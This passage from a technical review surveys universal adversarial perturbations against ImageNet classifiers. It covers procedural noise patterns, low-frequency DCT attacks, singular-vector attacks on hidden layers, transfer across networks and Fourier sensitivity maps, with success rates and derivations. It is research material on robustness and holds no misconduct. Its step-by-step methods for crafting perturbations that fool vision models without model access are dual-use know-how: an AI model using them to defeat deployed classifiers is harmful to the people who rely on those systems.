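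| Pattern | Few cycles per image | Smooth layout | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor, longer paper | Mostly yes, if the nominal periods are right | Mostly yes | 4 |
| Gabor, workshop paper | No, at least 25 | Yes, the stripes keep one direction | 3 |
| Perlin with the sine colour map | Usually no, apart from wide bands at peaks and valleys | Yes with one octave, less so with four | 4 |
| Simplex, 40-pixel grid | Yes, only a few | Yes | 1, plus the number of dimensions |
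| Worley, 100 points | Mostly yes, about 10 | Partly, since ridges separate the cells | 1 |

The parameter counts leave out the random choices, such as where the kernels or points go. These choices determine the exact picture but not its general look, and the attacker does not need to tune them.

Yan and colleagues suggest that procedural noise works partly by adding high-frequency elements to an image. This explanation fits their Perlin pattern and, to a lesser degree, their Gabor pattern, which has a period of 8 pixels, or 28 cycles per image. It fits Simplex and Worley noise less well, because both are mostly coarse. Worley noise still succeeded on ImageNet, so a mostly coarse pattern can be effective, as can the fine stripes in the workshop paper.

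### Attacks that restrict the spectrum

Other attacks are low-frequency by construction. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. It writes an image d pixels wide as a sum of cosine waves. Along each axis, the wave with index j is

$$\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{d}\left(i+\tfrac12\right)j\right],$$

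where i is the pixel position. It completes j/2 cycles across the image. The attack keeps only indices up to rd along each axis, so its highest frequency per axis is rd/2 cycles per image.

To see how much this limits an attacker, Guo and colleagues ran a white-box attack on ResNet-50 with different values of r:

| r | Highest frequency per axis | Values the attack can change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
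| 1 (no restriction) | 112 cycles | 150,528 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 14 cycles | 2,352 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 7 cycles | 588 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 3.5 cycles | 147 | 56.0% |

With the frequency restriction set to r = 1/8, the attack still succeeded on every image, though the mean squared size of its perturbations was 2.5 times as large as without the restriction. The main frequencies of all five published Gabor patterns are outside the range allowed at r = 1/8.

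A simpler test by Guo and colleagues is more relevant to untuned noise. They added random noise of a fixed total size to 1,000 photographs and measured how often ResNet-50 failed. Noise restricted to about r = 1/8 caused the most failures, and unrestricted noise caused the fewest. This is good evidence that coarse random noise is more harmful than ordinary random noise. It does not show that coarse noise is more harmful than fine stripes, because the wider ranges include coarse waves as well as fine ones. Guo and colleagues also fixed the total size of the perturbation, while procedural attacks limit the change to each pixel.

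Restricting the noise to low frequencies also reduced the median number of queries needed by the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label, from 4,020 to 1,128. The improvement could come from the lower frequencies, from having far fewer values to search, or from both. Procedural noise has even fewer values to search, only four parameters, whether its bands are coarse or fine.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated the effect of low frequency from the effect of a smaller search space. They ran a gradient-based attack that could use only low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT waves, with the same number of waves in each case. On 299-pixel images, their low ranges ended at about 16, 32, 64 or 128 cycles per image. The low range always did better than the other three, so the size of the search space was not the only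 thing that mattered.

However, restricting the attack to low frequencies helped it only against defended networks. On NASNet, an ordinary network, the attack did worse with the restriction than without it. On an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, it found perturbations in fewer steps with the restriction. This appears to be the network on which Co and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.90 for Gabor stripes. Sharma and colleagues found that defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as ordinary ones, and that the defences mainly helped against perturbations outside the low range.

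These results agree with the procedural noise experiments. Adversarial training seems to remove some of a network's sensitivity to fine perturbations but much less of its sensitivity to coarse ones, so coarse patterns work better against adversarially trained networks. Ordinary networks are sensitive to both, so fine Perlin bands and narrow Gabor stripes can also work against them. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether coarse perturbations are inherently harder to defend against or whether the training included too few of them.

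The advantage also depends on image size. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, a white-box attack on an adversarially trained network grew weaker as it was restricted to lower frequencies. Its success rate fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 26.5% with only the lowest four frequency indices per axis.

Coarse perturbations were again easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found that, at a budget of 16, perturbations restricted to 128 or fewer indices per axis were visible, although unrestricted ones were not. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) criticizes both attacks for the same problem and attributes it to setting one limit for all pixels regardless of frequency. Guo and colleagues describe their white-box perturbations as imperceptible, but these were much fainter, with a root-mean-square change of about 2 grey levels at r = 1/8.

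## How do procedural patterns compare with universal perturbations computed from a network?

Procedural patterns are weaker than the best universal perturbations computed from the target network's own weights, but about as strong as many computed from a different network. Most published comparisons use VGG-19, so this section focuses on that network.

### Building a perturbation image by image

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with a blank perturbation v and a set of photographs, and improves v one photograph at a time:

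1. Add v to the next photograph. If the predicted label has already changed, move on.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that would push this photograph across a decision boundary, where the predicted label switches.
3. Add that change to v and clip v to the budget.
4. Keep cycling through the photographs until v changes the label of a chosen share of them.

Finding the smallest change exactly is hard, so the algorithm uses DeepFool, an earlier method that treats the classifier as linear near the photograph and moves towards the nearest boundary. An update for one photograph can undo the success on an earlier one, so the algorithm needs several passes.

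The group computed v from 10,000 training photographs and tested it on 50,000 others. With a budget of 10, v changed 77.8% of predictions on VGG-19, 78.9% on GoogLeNet and 84.0% on ResNet-152. On two older networks, CaffeNet and VGG-F, it changed more than 93%. Even when computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than the number of categories, it changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions.

The same network can yield different universal perturbations. Shuffling the photographs used in the computation gave five perturbations for GoogLeNet that look alike but have little in common pixel by pixel. Their normalised inner products, which would be 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, were at most 0.1. A network is evidently sensitive to many different patterns, so it is less surprising that a texture formula can produce some of them.

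### Attacking a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ignored the labels and tried to disturb one hidden layer as much as possible. The layer turns an image x into a list of activations, f(x). Its Jacobian, J(x), is a matrix that gives the rate at which each activation changes with each pixel value. For a small perturbation v,

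$$f(x+v)-f(x)\approx J(x)\,v.$$

To make v universal, they add up the changes over a batch of b images and solve

$$\max_v\ \sum_{j=1}^{b}\|J(x_j)\,v\|_q^q\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v\|_\infty=\varepsilon.$$

With q = 2, this maximises the sum of the squared changes. A larger q gives more weight to the activations that change most. The solution is a singular vector of the matrix **J** that stacks the Jacobians of all the images, hence the name singular vector attack. (The workshop paper of Co and colleagues describes the same method but swaps the letters p and q for the two norms.)

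For an early layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, **J** would fill about 30 terabytes. The attack never stores it, because standard deep learning software can multiply a vector by **J** or its transpose directly. It then uses the power method, which repeats one update until v stops changing:

$$v\leftarrow\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\big(\mathbf J^\top\psi_q(\mathbf J v)\big),\qquad \psi_q(z)=\operatorname{sgn}(z)\,|z|^{q-1}.$$

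The expression inside the outer sign function is the gradient of the objective, up to a constant factor. The update moves every pixel value to the limit in the direction of its gradient. Because the objective is convex, it never falls below its tangent plane, so the update cannot lower the objective. The iteration can still stop at a pattern that is only locally optimal.

Suppose an image is a row of four pixels and the layer has two units, each computing twice its middle pixel minus the two neighbours. With a budget of 1, stripes two pixels wide, (1, 1, −1, −1), change the two activations by 2 and −2. For q = 2, the gradient is proportional to (−2, 6, −6, 2), so the update gives (−1, 1, −1, 1). These one-pixel stripes change the activations by 4 and −4, the largest changes this budget allows, and further updates don't alter the stripes.

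The sign function also makes a finished pattern change every pixel value by the full budget. These perturbations therefore have hard edges, like procedural noise reduced to the sign of each value.

Khrulkov and Oseledets computed their main patterns from 64 images, with q = 10 and a budget of 10. The singular value in the table is the size of the change in activations for a budget of 1.

| VGG-19 layer | Convolutions up to that point | Singular value | Changed predictions |
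|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 4 | 785 | 60% |
| Third block, first convolution | 5 | 1,275 | 33% |
| Third block, second convolution | 6 | 1,601 | 50% |
| Third block, third convolution | 7 | 3,064 | 52% |

The best patterns changed 52% of predictions on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. A perturbation computed from the second pooling layer of VGG-19 using 16 images changed 56%, and lowering q to about 5 raised the rate to roughly 63%. The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed about 3,000 images to reach a similar rate, but it is stronger with 10,000.

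In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2025) later added a limit on how many pixel values may change. They use a truncated power method to look for sparse singular vectors and report that these also work as attacks, so a universal perturbation does not have to be a texture that covers the whole image.

### Do early filters explain Gabor noise?

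The singular vectors for early layers look like stripes, ripples and edges. Co and colleagues noticed that Gabor noise looks similar, and tested whether noise generated from a formula could replace perturbations computed from a network. They proposed that, because networks trained on photographs learn early filters that resemble Gabor kernels, a Gabor texture should excite those filters all over the image. The disturbance would then reach the output on most images, whatever they show.

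The links in this argument have quite different support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Early filters resemble Gabor kernels and colour blobs | Earlier studies displayed the learned filters |
| A matching texture changes their output strongly | Follows mathematically for a single linear filter |
| Disturbing an early layer causes errors on many images | The singular vector attack shows this for its own patterns |
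| Procedural noise causes errors in this way | Visual resemblance and indirect evidence |

The mathematics behind the second claim is simple. A perturbation with budget ε can change the output of a filter with weights h₁, …, hₙ by at most ε times the sum of |hₖ|. It reaches this maximum when every pixel changes by ε with the same sign as its weight. Random noise of the same size typically changes the output by ε times the square root of the sum of hₖ². The maximum is at most √n times this typical change. The first filters of ResNet-50 cover 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, so they have 147 weights, and a perfectly matched texture could change their output up to about 12 times as much as random noise.

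Real filters respond less strongly than this, because their weights are unequal and because a grey pattern cannot match a filter that responds to colour. A filter's output also alternates between positive and negative as it moves across the stripes. But a regularly repeating pattern can affect every part of the image. Tsuzuku and Sato note that plain waves are the singular vectors of linear convolutional layers.

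If the explanation holds for VGG-19, however, it probably concerns combinations of filters rather than the first layer alone. VGG-19's first filters are 3 pixels wide, too small to hold a Gabor kernel with several stripes. Its best layer in the table above comes after four convolutions, and each unit there takes input from a patch 16 pixels wide, which fits about three stripes with a period of 5 pixels.

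Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest informally that their attack works by ruining edge detection, which also supports the idea. Their patterns add many new edges to a photograph and resemble images that strongly activate edge-detecting units in GoogLeNet. Their most effective pattern across networks, computed from VGG-19, also has clear edges. It changed 60% of VGG-16's predictions and 47% of ResNet-50's, in each case more than the best pattern computed from that network's own layers.

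Fast Feature Fool, a method by Konda Reddy Mopuri and colleagues, gives further indirect support. It computes a perturbation without any photographs, by making the activations in every layer as large as possible. The resulting perturbation changes many predictions, which shows that overexciting hidden layers can be enough to cause errors, but not that Gabor textures overexcite them.

The size of the disturbance also predicts the number of errors poorly. On VGG-19, the pattern from the layer with a singular value of 1,275 changed 33% of predictions, while the pattern from the layer with a singular value of 785 changed 60%. Activations in different layers are not on a common scale, so this comparison does not rule out a link between the two, but it does mean that a strong response in some layer would not by itself explain the errors.

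In the main experiment, Gabor patterns with nominally broad stripes did better than those with narrow ones, and this is the result that fits the hypothesis least well. A filter 7 pixels wide responds very little to smooth stripes with a period of 150 pixels, because they change all the pixels it covers by nearly the same amount. Either the hard edges of these stripes cause much of the effect, or the relevant units are deeper in the network, where each one covers a larger patch, or the nominal periods are wrong because of the kernel window.

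Recording the activations would help decide between these explanations. Co and colleagues measured only the networks' outputs and suggested studying the hidden activations in future work. A good test would measure how much Gabor, Perlin and random noise of equal size disturb each layer, and check whether the patterns that disturb a given layer most also cause the most errors.

Their explanation for why Perlin noise beats Gabor noise is equally tentative. Based on how the patterns look, they describe Gabor noise as a simple collection of low-level features and Perlin noise as a more complex mixture.

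### Strength at similar budgets

Yan and colleagues compared their procedural patterns with computed universal perturbations on VGG-19, using a budget of about 10. Four-dimensional Simplex noise caused errors on 55.2% of images and Worley noise with 100 points on 56.0%, compared with 39.9% to 54.3% for the computed perturbations. Some of the computed perturbations came from other networks, and others came from VGG-19 but were computed without any photographs.

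The comparison leaves out the strongest computed perturbation, which was made from VGG-19 with photographs, and Worley noise beats the best one included by less than 2 percentage points. The rates also count all errors against the true label, although VGG-19 misclassifies about 29% of images without any perturbation. After correcting for these errors, Worley noise fools the network on at least 38% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with at least 35% for the best computed perturbation included and at least 15% for the weakest.

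The computed perturbations also seem to have been weaker than they should have been. One was made with GD-UAP, a later method by Mopuri and colleagues that also works without photographs. When computed from VGG-19, this perturbation has an error rate of 52.3% in this comparison, but a published rate of changed predictions of 64.7%. The two rates count different things, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points, because the perturbation would then have to turn at least 12% of all images from wrong to right.

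Two GD-UAP results for VGG-based perturbations reappear, to four decimal places, as results for GoogLeNet-based perturbations with different data. At least one pair is probably a copying mistake.

Studies that count changed predictions give a fairer comparison. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) replaced DeepFool with ordinary gradient steps on small batches of images and collected the published rates of other methods. The next table combines its figures for VGG-19 with those of the earlier studies.

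| Perturbation | Information used | Budget | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | VGG-19 weights, ImageNet photographs | 10 | 95.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, targeted | VGG-19 weights, other photographs | 10 | 91.6% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | VGG-19 weights, ImageNet photographs | 10 | 77.8% |
| GD-UAP | VGG-19 weights, no photographs | 10 | 64.7% |
| Khrulkov and Oseledets | VGG-19 weights, 64 photographs | 10 | 60% |
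| Fast Feature Fool | VGG-19 weights, no photographs | 10 | 43.6% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, transferred | VGG-16 weights, ImageNet photographs | 10 | 73.1% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, transferred | GoogLeNet weights, ImageNet photographs | 10 | 39.8% |
| Median random Gabor pattern | None | 12 | 55.5% |
| Median random noise | None | 12 | 21.0% |

The Gabor pattern has a slightly larger budget. When Yan and colleagues lowered the budget from about 12 to about 10, both Simplex and Worley noise lost 6 points on VGG-19. If Gabor noise lost as much, its median would be about 50%. That is well below the results of the best perturbations computed from VGG-19, but not far below that of the singular vector attack that inspired Gabor noise's use.

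An attacker gains much less from the weights of a different network. At a budget of 10, the newer perturbations of Zhang and colleagues changed 48.8% of VGG-19's predictions when computed from GoogLeNet, 55.1% from ResNet-152 and 58.7% from AlexNet. These rates are close to that of an average Gabor pattern. Only VGG-16, which has almost the same design as VGG-19, gave a much stronger perturbation, at 83.0%.

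As in the earlier transfer comparison, each perturbation comes from a single network. Perlin noise would probably do better than Gabor noise here, but Co and colleagues tested it only with a perturbation budget of 16.

Attackers can also search for a universal perturbation without gradients or a texture formula. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of perturbations, scores each on a batch of photographs, combines the better ones and adds random changes. After 64 generations, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 30.9% for ResNet-50 and from 69.8% to 40.6% for GoogLeNet. It fell less for ViT-B/16, a transformer, from 81.1% to 58.2%.

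These results do not use an equivalent perturbation budget, because Wang and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to its standard deviation across the training images and penalise the total size of the perturbation. Their search also has to run the network on many photographs. The study does show that an attacker with enough access to the network's outputs but no gradients is not limited to a four-parameter texture.

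### A few favoured labels or many

Computed perturbations tend to cause certain wrong labels more than others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from one GoogLeNet label to another if most images in the first category were given the second label after perturbation. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within a cluster most of them pointed to one label. The group suggests that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Their algorithm doesn't target any particular label, so the preference for these labels comes from the network.

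Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-19's logits, the raw scores it gives every label before converting them into probabilities, instead of only its top label. They recorded the logits for a photograph alone, a perturbation alone and the sum of the two, then correlated the sum's logits with those of each input. The input with the stronger correlation has more influence on the network's output for the sum.

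They first checked the method by adding pairs of photographs together. In one pair, the sum correlated at 0.88 with one photograph and 0.19 with the other, and VGG-19 labelled both the sum and the more strongly correlated photograph "wood rabbit". In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs. In 96% of those cases, that photograph was the one with the higher correlation.

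After Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (about 25 levels on the 0–255 scale) was added to a photograph, the logits still correlated at 0.91 with those of the original. With a much smaller universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion", that correlation fell to nearly zero, and the logits mostly followed those of the perturbation alone. An untargeted perturbation also dominated the photograph, but less strongly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain strong features of their own, and that photographs act like noise added to them.

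The main correlation tests use only one photograph, but a second result also supports the idea that photographs act only as noise. If they do, an attacker should not need photographs from the network's training data. Targeted perturbations computed with unrelated photographs from COCO still changed 91.6% of VGG-19's predictions, compared with 95.0% for an untargeted perturbation computed with ImageNet.

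Most procedural patterns seem to work differently from perturbations computed from a network. For about 90% of Gabor patterns, as reported above, the most common wrong label accounts for at most 9% of images. The photograph must still influence which wrong label appears, because most images would get the same label if the pattern's own features overrode those of the photograph.

The errors could still be concentrated in a small group of labels. An even spread over 1,000 labels would give each one 0.1% of the images. 9% is 90 times that, and a dozen labels at that rate could account for every image. The number of labels needed to cover, say, 80% of the errors would measure this concentration better than the top label's share.

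The "window screen" pattern is closer to a computed perturbation, since 37.8% of the images it fools receive that label. But the targeted perturbations of Zhang and colleagues pushed about 72% of all images to "sea lion" on VGG-19. Part of this difference arises because their attack aimed at a chosen label. Even their untargeted method, however, raises the strongest wrong label during optimisation and can therefore settle on one that works for many images, whereas a random Gabor pattern is not optimised at all.

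A computed perturbation also loses most of its bias toward one label when it is applied to a different network. The "sea lion" perturbation computed from ResNet-152 caused that network to classify 70.2% of images as sea lions. On VGG-19 it still changed 55.1% of predictions, but only 1.1% of images were classified as sea lions. On a network of a different design, it therefore behaves much like procedural noise, changing predictions without steering them to a particular label.

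For targeted perturbations, the choice of loss function matters little, while the network that the attacker starts from seems to matter much more. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) compared the logits of perturbations computed from the same network with different loss functions, and found correlations of about 0.9.

### Frequency content

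Computed universal perturbations usually contain a lot of fine detail. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) claims that universal perturbations that fool a classifier on most images are "a strictly high-frequency phenomenon".

Their explanation starts with photographs having most of their energy at low and middle frequencies, so a fine perturbation overlaps with little of the image's own content. In one experiment, they took the content of one frequency band from an image, scaled it to a fixed size and added it to a photograph. The higher the band, the more the network's output for the sum resembled its output for the added content alone. Frequency seemed to matter even more than the size of the added content.

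With a budget of 10, filtering out the low frequencies of a computed universal perturbation lowered the rate of changed predictions only from 94.4% to 90.1% on VGG-19 and from 92.6% to 92.3% on VGG-16. The drop was larger on ResNet-152, from 86.7% to 78.4%. High frequencies are therefore enough for a strong universal attack, at least on ordinary networks.

It is much less certain that fine components are also necessary to fool a network. Worley noise is mostly coarse, yet it fooled Inception v3 on at least 53% of the images that the network had classified correctly, if the network's error rate on clean images matched the one that Co and colleagues measured. Fine components could still be strictly necessary, but only if the effect depends on those in the ridges between the noise's cells. Filtering them out would test this directly.

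The 2021 paper also measures frequency in a way that does not suit stripes. It uses the entropy of the Fourier image, E = −Σ P log P, which is high when the values are widely spread. Zhang and colleagues treat higher entropy as a sign of more high-frequency content, but the formula does not depend on where in the spectrum the values are. Fine, regular stripes have nearly all their energy at one frequency, so their entropy is low, and the measure could rank them as coarser than a photograph. It works better for comparing photographs with irregular noise.

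The spectrum of a computed perturbation also depends on the limit that the attacker has to respect. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, replaced the uniform limit per pixel with a separate limit for each frequency band. They divide the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and use the discrete cosine transform to split each block into 64 bands. A model of human vision gives the smallest visible change t in each band, and the attack may use

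$$\hat t=\big[\lambda_l(1-S(f))+\lambda_h S(f)\big]\,t,$$

where f is the band's frequency and S rises smoothly from 0 for coarse bands to 1 for fine ones. The constants λ_l and λ_h set how far coarse and fine changes may exceed the visible minimum. Deng and Karam found that they could relax the limit for fine bands without making the perturbation much easier to see.

A neural network then generates the perturbation within these limits. Deng and Karam attacked four kinds of classifier on six collections of texture images, such as fabrics and ground surfaces. On four of the collections, their method changed more predictions than existing universal attacks with a uniform budget of 10, and on the other two it was generally comparable. Its perturbations were also less visible. Classifying textures is a different task from classifying ImageNet photographs, but the results show that a uniform budget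 can allow easily noticed changes that the attack doesn't need.

Procedural attacks have so far used a uniform amplitude limit. If the limit depended on visibility instead, fine stripes could have a larger amplitude than broad ones, and might outperform some coarse patterns that work better at ε = 16.

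## Do different networks share the same sensitivity?

A procedural pattern that fools one convolutional ImageNet classifier on many images usually fools others too. The reason is less clear, because the networks tested have so much in common. No published study appears to have tested Perlin or Gabor patterns on vision transformers, CLIP-type models or vision-language models, so the evidence about those models is indirect.

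### One set of patterns on five networks

In Co and colleagues' main experiment, the patterns' evasion rates on one network correlate with their rates on another at 0.80 or more. The rates agree strongly across all five networks for Gabor noise, but for Perlin noise the adversarially trained copy of IRv2 differs noticeably from the other four because thin bands work less well on it.

A high correlation means that the patterns rank in a similar order on each network, but the networks can still fail at different rates. The strong Perlin pattern described earlier has an evasion rate of 86.7% on VGG-19, 58.2% on IRv2 and 45.9% on the adversarially trained network. It causes errors on at least 81% of the images that VGG-19 had classified correctly, compared with at least 32% for the adversarially trained network.

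A correlation of 0.80 does not require detailed agreement either. Suppose that a quarter of the patterns are weak on every network, with rates 20 points below the rest. Suppose also that all other variation has a standard deviation of 4 points and is unrelated between networks. The correlation would then be

$$\frac{0.25\times0.75\times20^2}{0.25\times0.75\times20^2+4^2}=\frac{75}{91}\approx 0.82.$$

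This is a real possibility for Gabor noise, whose patterns split into a weak group and a strong one.

The workshop paper provides a stricter test because all its patterns have narrow stripes. Co and colleagues still found correlations of at least 0.74 between networks. They also took the ten patterns that worked best on VGG-19 and looked up their rates on the other two networks.

| Network | Median Gabor pattern | 75th percentile | VGG-19's ten best patterns |
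|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 61.5% | 69.7% to 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 50.1% | 50.7% to 53.4% |
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 36.9% | 37.9% to 39.4% |

All ten patterns are in the top quarter on both other networks, but their lead over the median pattern shrinks from about 15 points on VGG-19 to between 3 and 7 points on the others. Some shrinkage is inevitable because rates vary less on those networks and the lead on VGG-19 was partly due to chance. An attacker who tunes a Gabor pattern on one network can therefore expect only a small gain on another.

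Which photographs are most sensitive varies more from network to network. An image's average sensitivity on one Inception model correlates with its sensitivity on another at 0.79 or more. For VGG-19 and ResNet-50, the correlations with the other models range from 0.56 to 0.81. As before, images that the networks misclassified even without the noise probably inflate these figures.

Co and colleagues attribute the agreement to the networks' shared ImageNet training set, learning algorithm and convolutional layers. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because all five networks have all three. The adversarially trained network provides the best clue, because it has the same architecture as IRv2 but different training. Its weaker agreement on Perlin noise suggests that the training method matters, but does not show whether data or convolutions matter more.

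### Measuring a frequency sensitivity profile

Comparing networks on simple waves, one frequency at a time, makes it easier to see what they have in common. A frequency sensitivity profile is a model's error rate as a function of the spatial frequency of a fixed-size perturbation. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured it with a Fourier heat map, using pixel values between 0 and 1:

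1. Choose a pair of numbers (i, j), the cycles that a wave makes down and across the image.
2. Create the wave U with this frequency, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1.
3. Add it to each test image X, giving X + rvU. The number v sets the size of the perturbation, and r is randomly 1 or −1.
4. Record the model's error rate as the colour of the point (i, j).
5. Repeat this for the other frequencies.

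The group treats each colour channel independently. If r differs between channels, most of the stripes are coloured, whereas procedural noise is probably grey.

On ImageNet, v is 15.7. If this applies to each channel, the wave on a 224-pixel image has a peak of

$$255\times\frac{15.7\sqrt2}{224}\approx 25$$

grey levels, well above the budget of 16 for Perlin noise. On CIFAR-10, v is 4, which gives a peak of about 45.

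An ordinary ResNet-50 is highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies on the map. Some waves reduce its accuracy from 76% to below 30%, and with v = 24 some reduce it to below 10%. Yin and colleagues note that an attacker could use such waves without access to the model.

However, the ImageNet map shows only the central 63 × 63 frequencies, up to 31 cycles per image along each axis. The Nyquist limit is 112, so the "high" frequencies on this map are fairly coarse stripes, about 7 pixels per cycle. Four of the five published Gabor patterns have main frequencies above 31 cycles per image, although a diagonal pattern can somewhat exceed 31 overall and still fit on the map.

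The ResNet-50 map of Yin and colleagues stops at waves with 31 cycles, which is only 28% of the way to the Nyquist limit. This restricted range probably explains the apparent disagreement with Tsuzuku and Sato, who made similar maps for four ImageNet networks and found the greatest sensitivity at middle frequencies and relative robustness at high ones.

### How training and data change the profile

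Networks with the same architecture can be sensitive to quite different frequencies, depending on how they were trained. Yin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in three ways: normally, with Gaussian noise added to the training images, and with adversarial training. The normally trained network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made the network much more robust at higher frequencies but less robust at the very lowest. With noise from only the lowest frequency band, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

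On ImageNet, training with Gaussian noise changed ResNet-50 in a similar way. AutoAugment, which trains on a learned mixture of image transformations, instead gave the largest robust area around the centre of the map. Networks with the same architecture and dataset can therefore have different sensitivity profiles.

In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured sensitivity with the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the input image. This measure describes the response to very small changes, while a heat map records errors under larger ones. They found that models are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, training method and architecture.

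A profile does not fully predict how a model responds to more complex patterns. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as artificial fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the foggiest images fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The noise and the fog had the same average mix of frequencies but arranged them differently, and the arrangement evidently matters. This limits what a heat map can show about Perlin noise, because the bands in Perlin noise depend on how its waves line up.

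### Why convolutions respond strongly to waves

There is a mathematical reason to expect convolutional networks to be sensitive to waves. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position. For a row of N pixels and a filter h, the output at position n is

$$(h*x)[n]=\sum_m h[m]\,x[n-m].$$

Assume that the row wraps around, so that the pixel after the last one is the first. This is called a circular convolution. If the input is a complex wave with k cycles, x[n] = exp(2πikn/N), the output is

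$$\sum_m h[m]\,e^{2\pi i k(n-m)/N}
=\underbrace{\Big(\sum_m h[m]\,e^{-2\pi i km/N}\Big)}_{H(k)}\,e^{2\pi i kn/N}.$$

The convolution keeps the wave's frequency and multiplies the wave by a number H(k) that does not depend on position, so the wave is an eigenvector of the convolution.

The N possible waves are orthogonal, and any input is a sum of them. If c(k) is the amount of wave k in the input, with each wave scaled to length 1, then

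$$\|h*x\|_2^2=\sum_k |H(k)|^2\,|c(k)|^2.$$

For an input of fixed total size, the output is therefore largest when the whole input is at the frequency with the largest |H(k)|. The waves are singular vectors of the convolution, and the values |H(k)| are its singular values. For a filter with real weights, k and −k have the same gain, so the two complex waves can combine into an ordinary sine or cosine.

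The filter from the earlier four-pixel example, (−1, 2, −1), has the gain

$$H(k)=2-2\cos(2\pi k/N).$$

| Input | Gain |
|---|---|
| Even brightness | 0 |
| Stripes with a period of 8 pixels | 0.59 |
| Stripes with a period of 4 pixels | 2 |
| Stripes with a period of 2 pixels | 4 |

This filter amplifies the finest stripes most. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels would do the opposite.

In two dimensions, the same argument applies to waves in any direction. With several colour channels, each singular vector is still a single wave, with its own strength in each channel. Tsuzuku and Sato also extend the result to stacks of convolutions without nonlinear steps. The frequency stays the same from layer to layer and the gains multiply, so small differences in gain can compound. If each of ten single-channel layers amplified one wave twice as much as another, the ratio of their strengths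 would grow by a factor of 1,024. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and batch normalisation at test time do not change the argument.

The frequency a network amplifies most depends on the filter weights it learns from data, so the result does not determine that frequency. Convolution therefore gives a reason why two networks might both be sensitive to waves, but not why they would be sensitive to the same ones.

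Small filters make the gain change gradually with frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato trained filters 3 pixels wide to respond strongly to one wave and found that they also responded to waves of similar frequency. Sensitive frequencies therefore form connected areas on a heat map, which makes effective frequencies easier to find.

### Where the argument weakens

Real networks usually pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, and this disturbs the wave near the edges. The effect is small in the first layer but reaches further into the image with each later layer.

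Stride is a more serious complication. A layer with stride 2 computes an output only at every second position, so different waves can become indistinguishable. On a 224-pixel image, for example, a wave with 102 cycles produces the same pattern as one with 10. The singular vectors become mixtures of such waves, with up to four in each when the stride is 2 in both directions.

The argument does not hold for nonlinear steps. The common ReLU function sets negative values to zero, which spreads a wave's energy to other frequencies. The amount spread varies between photographs because the photograph affects which values are negative. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, also mixes frequencies. And as the singular vector attack showed, a larger disturbance in a hidden layer need not cause more errors.

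The argument is best read as a reason to try waves, and experiments have to show whether they work.

### The single Fourier attack

Tsuzuku and Sato tried this with the single Fourier attack, the stripe attack from the first section. It adds the same wave to all three colour channels of every image and keeps the wave's peak within the budget. An attacker can test every frequency on a small batch of images and keep the one that changes the most labels. A 224-pixel image has about 25,000 distinct frequencies, so an attacker with few queries would need Bayesian optimisation or a coarser search.

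For ImageNet, the group averaged the heat maps of four networks and used the best frequency for all of them. The table shows the share of predictions that changed. The signed wave keeps only the sign of each value, which gives the stripes hard edges.

| Perturbation | Budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Smooth wave | 10 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
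| Signed wave | 10 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Best available computed perturbation | 10 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| Random noise | 20 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| Smooth wave | 20 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |
| Signed wave | 20 | 74.1% | 66.9% | 79.0% | 62.5% |

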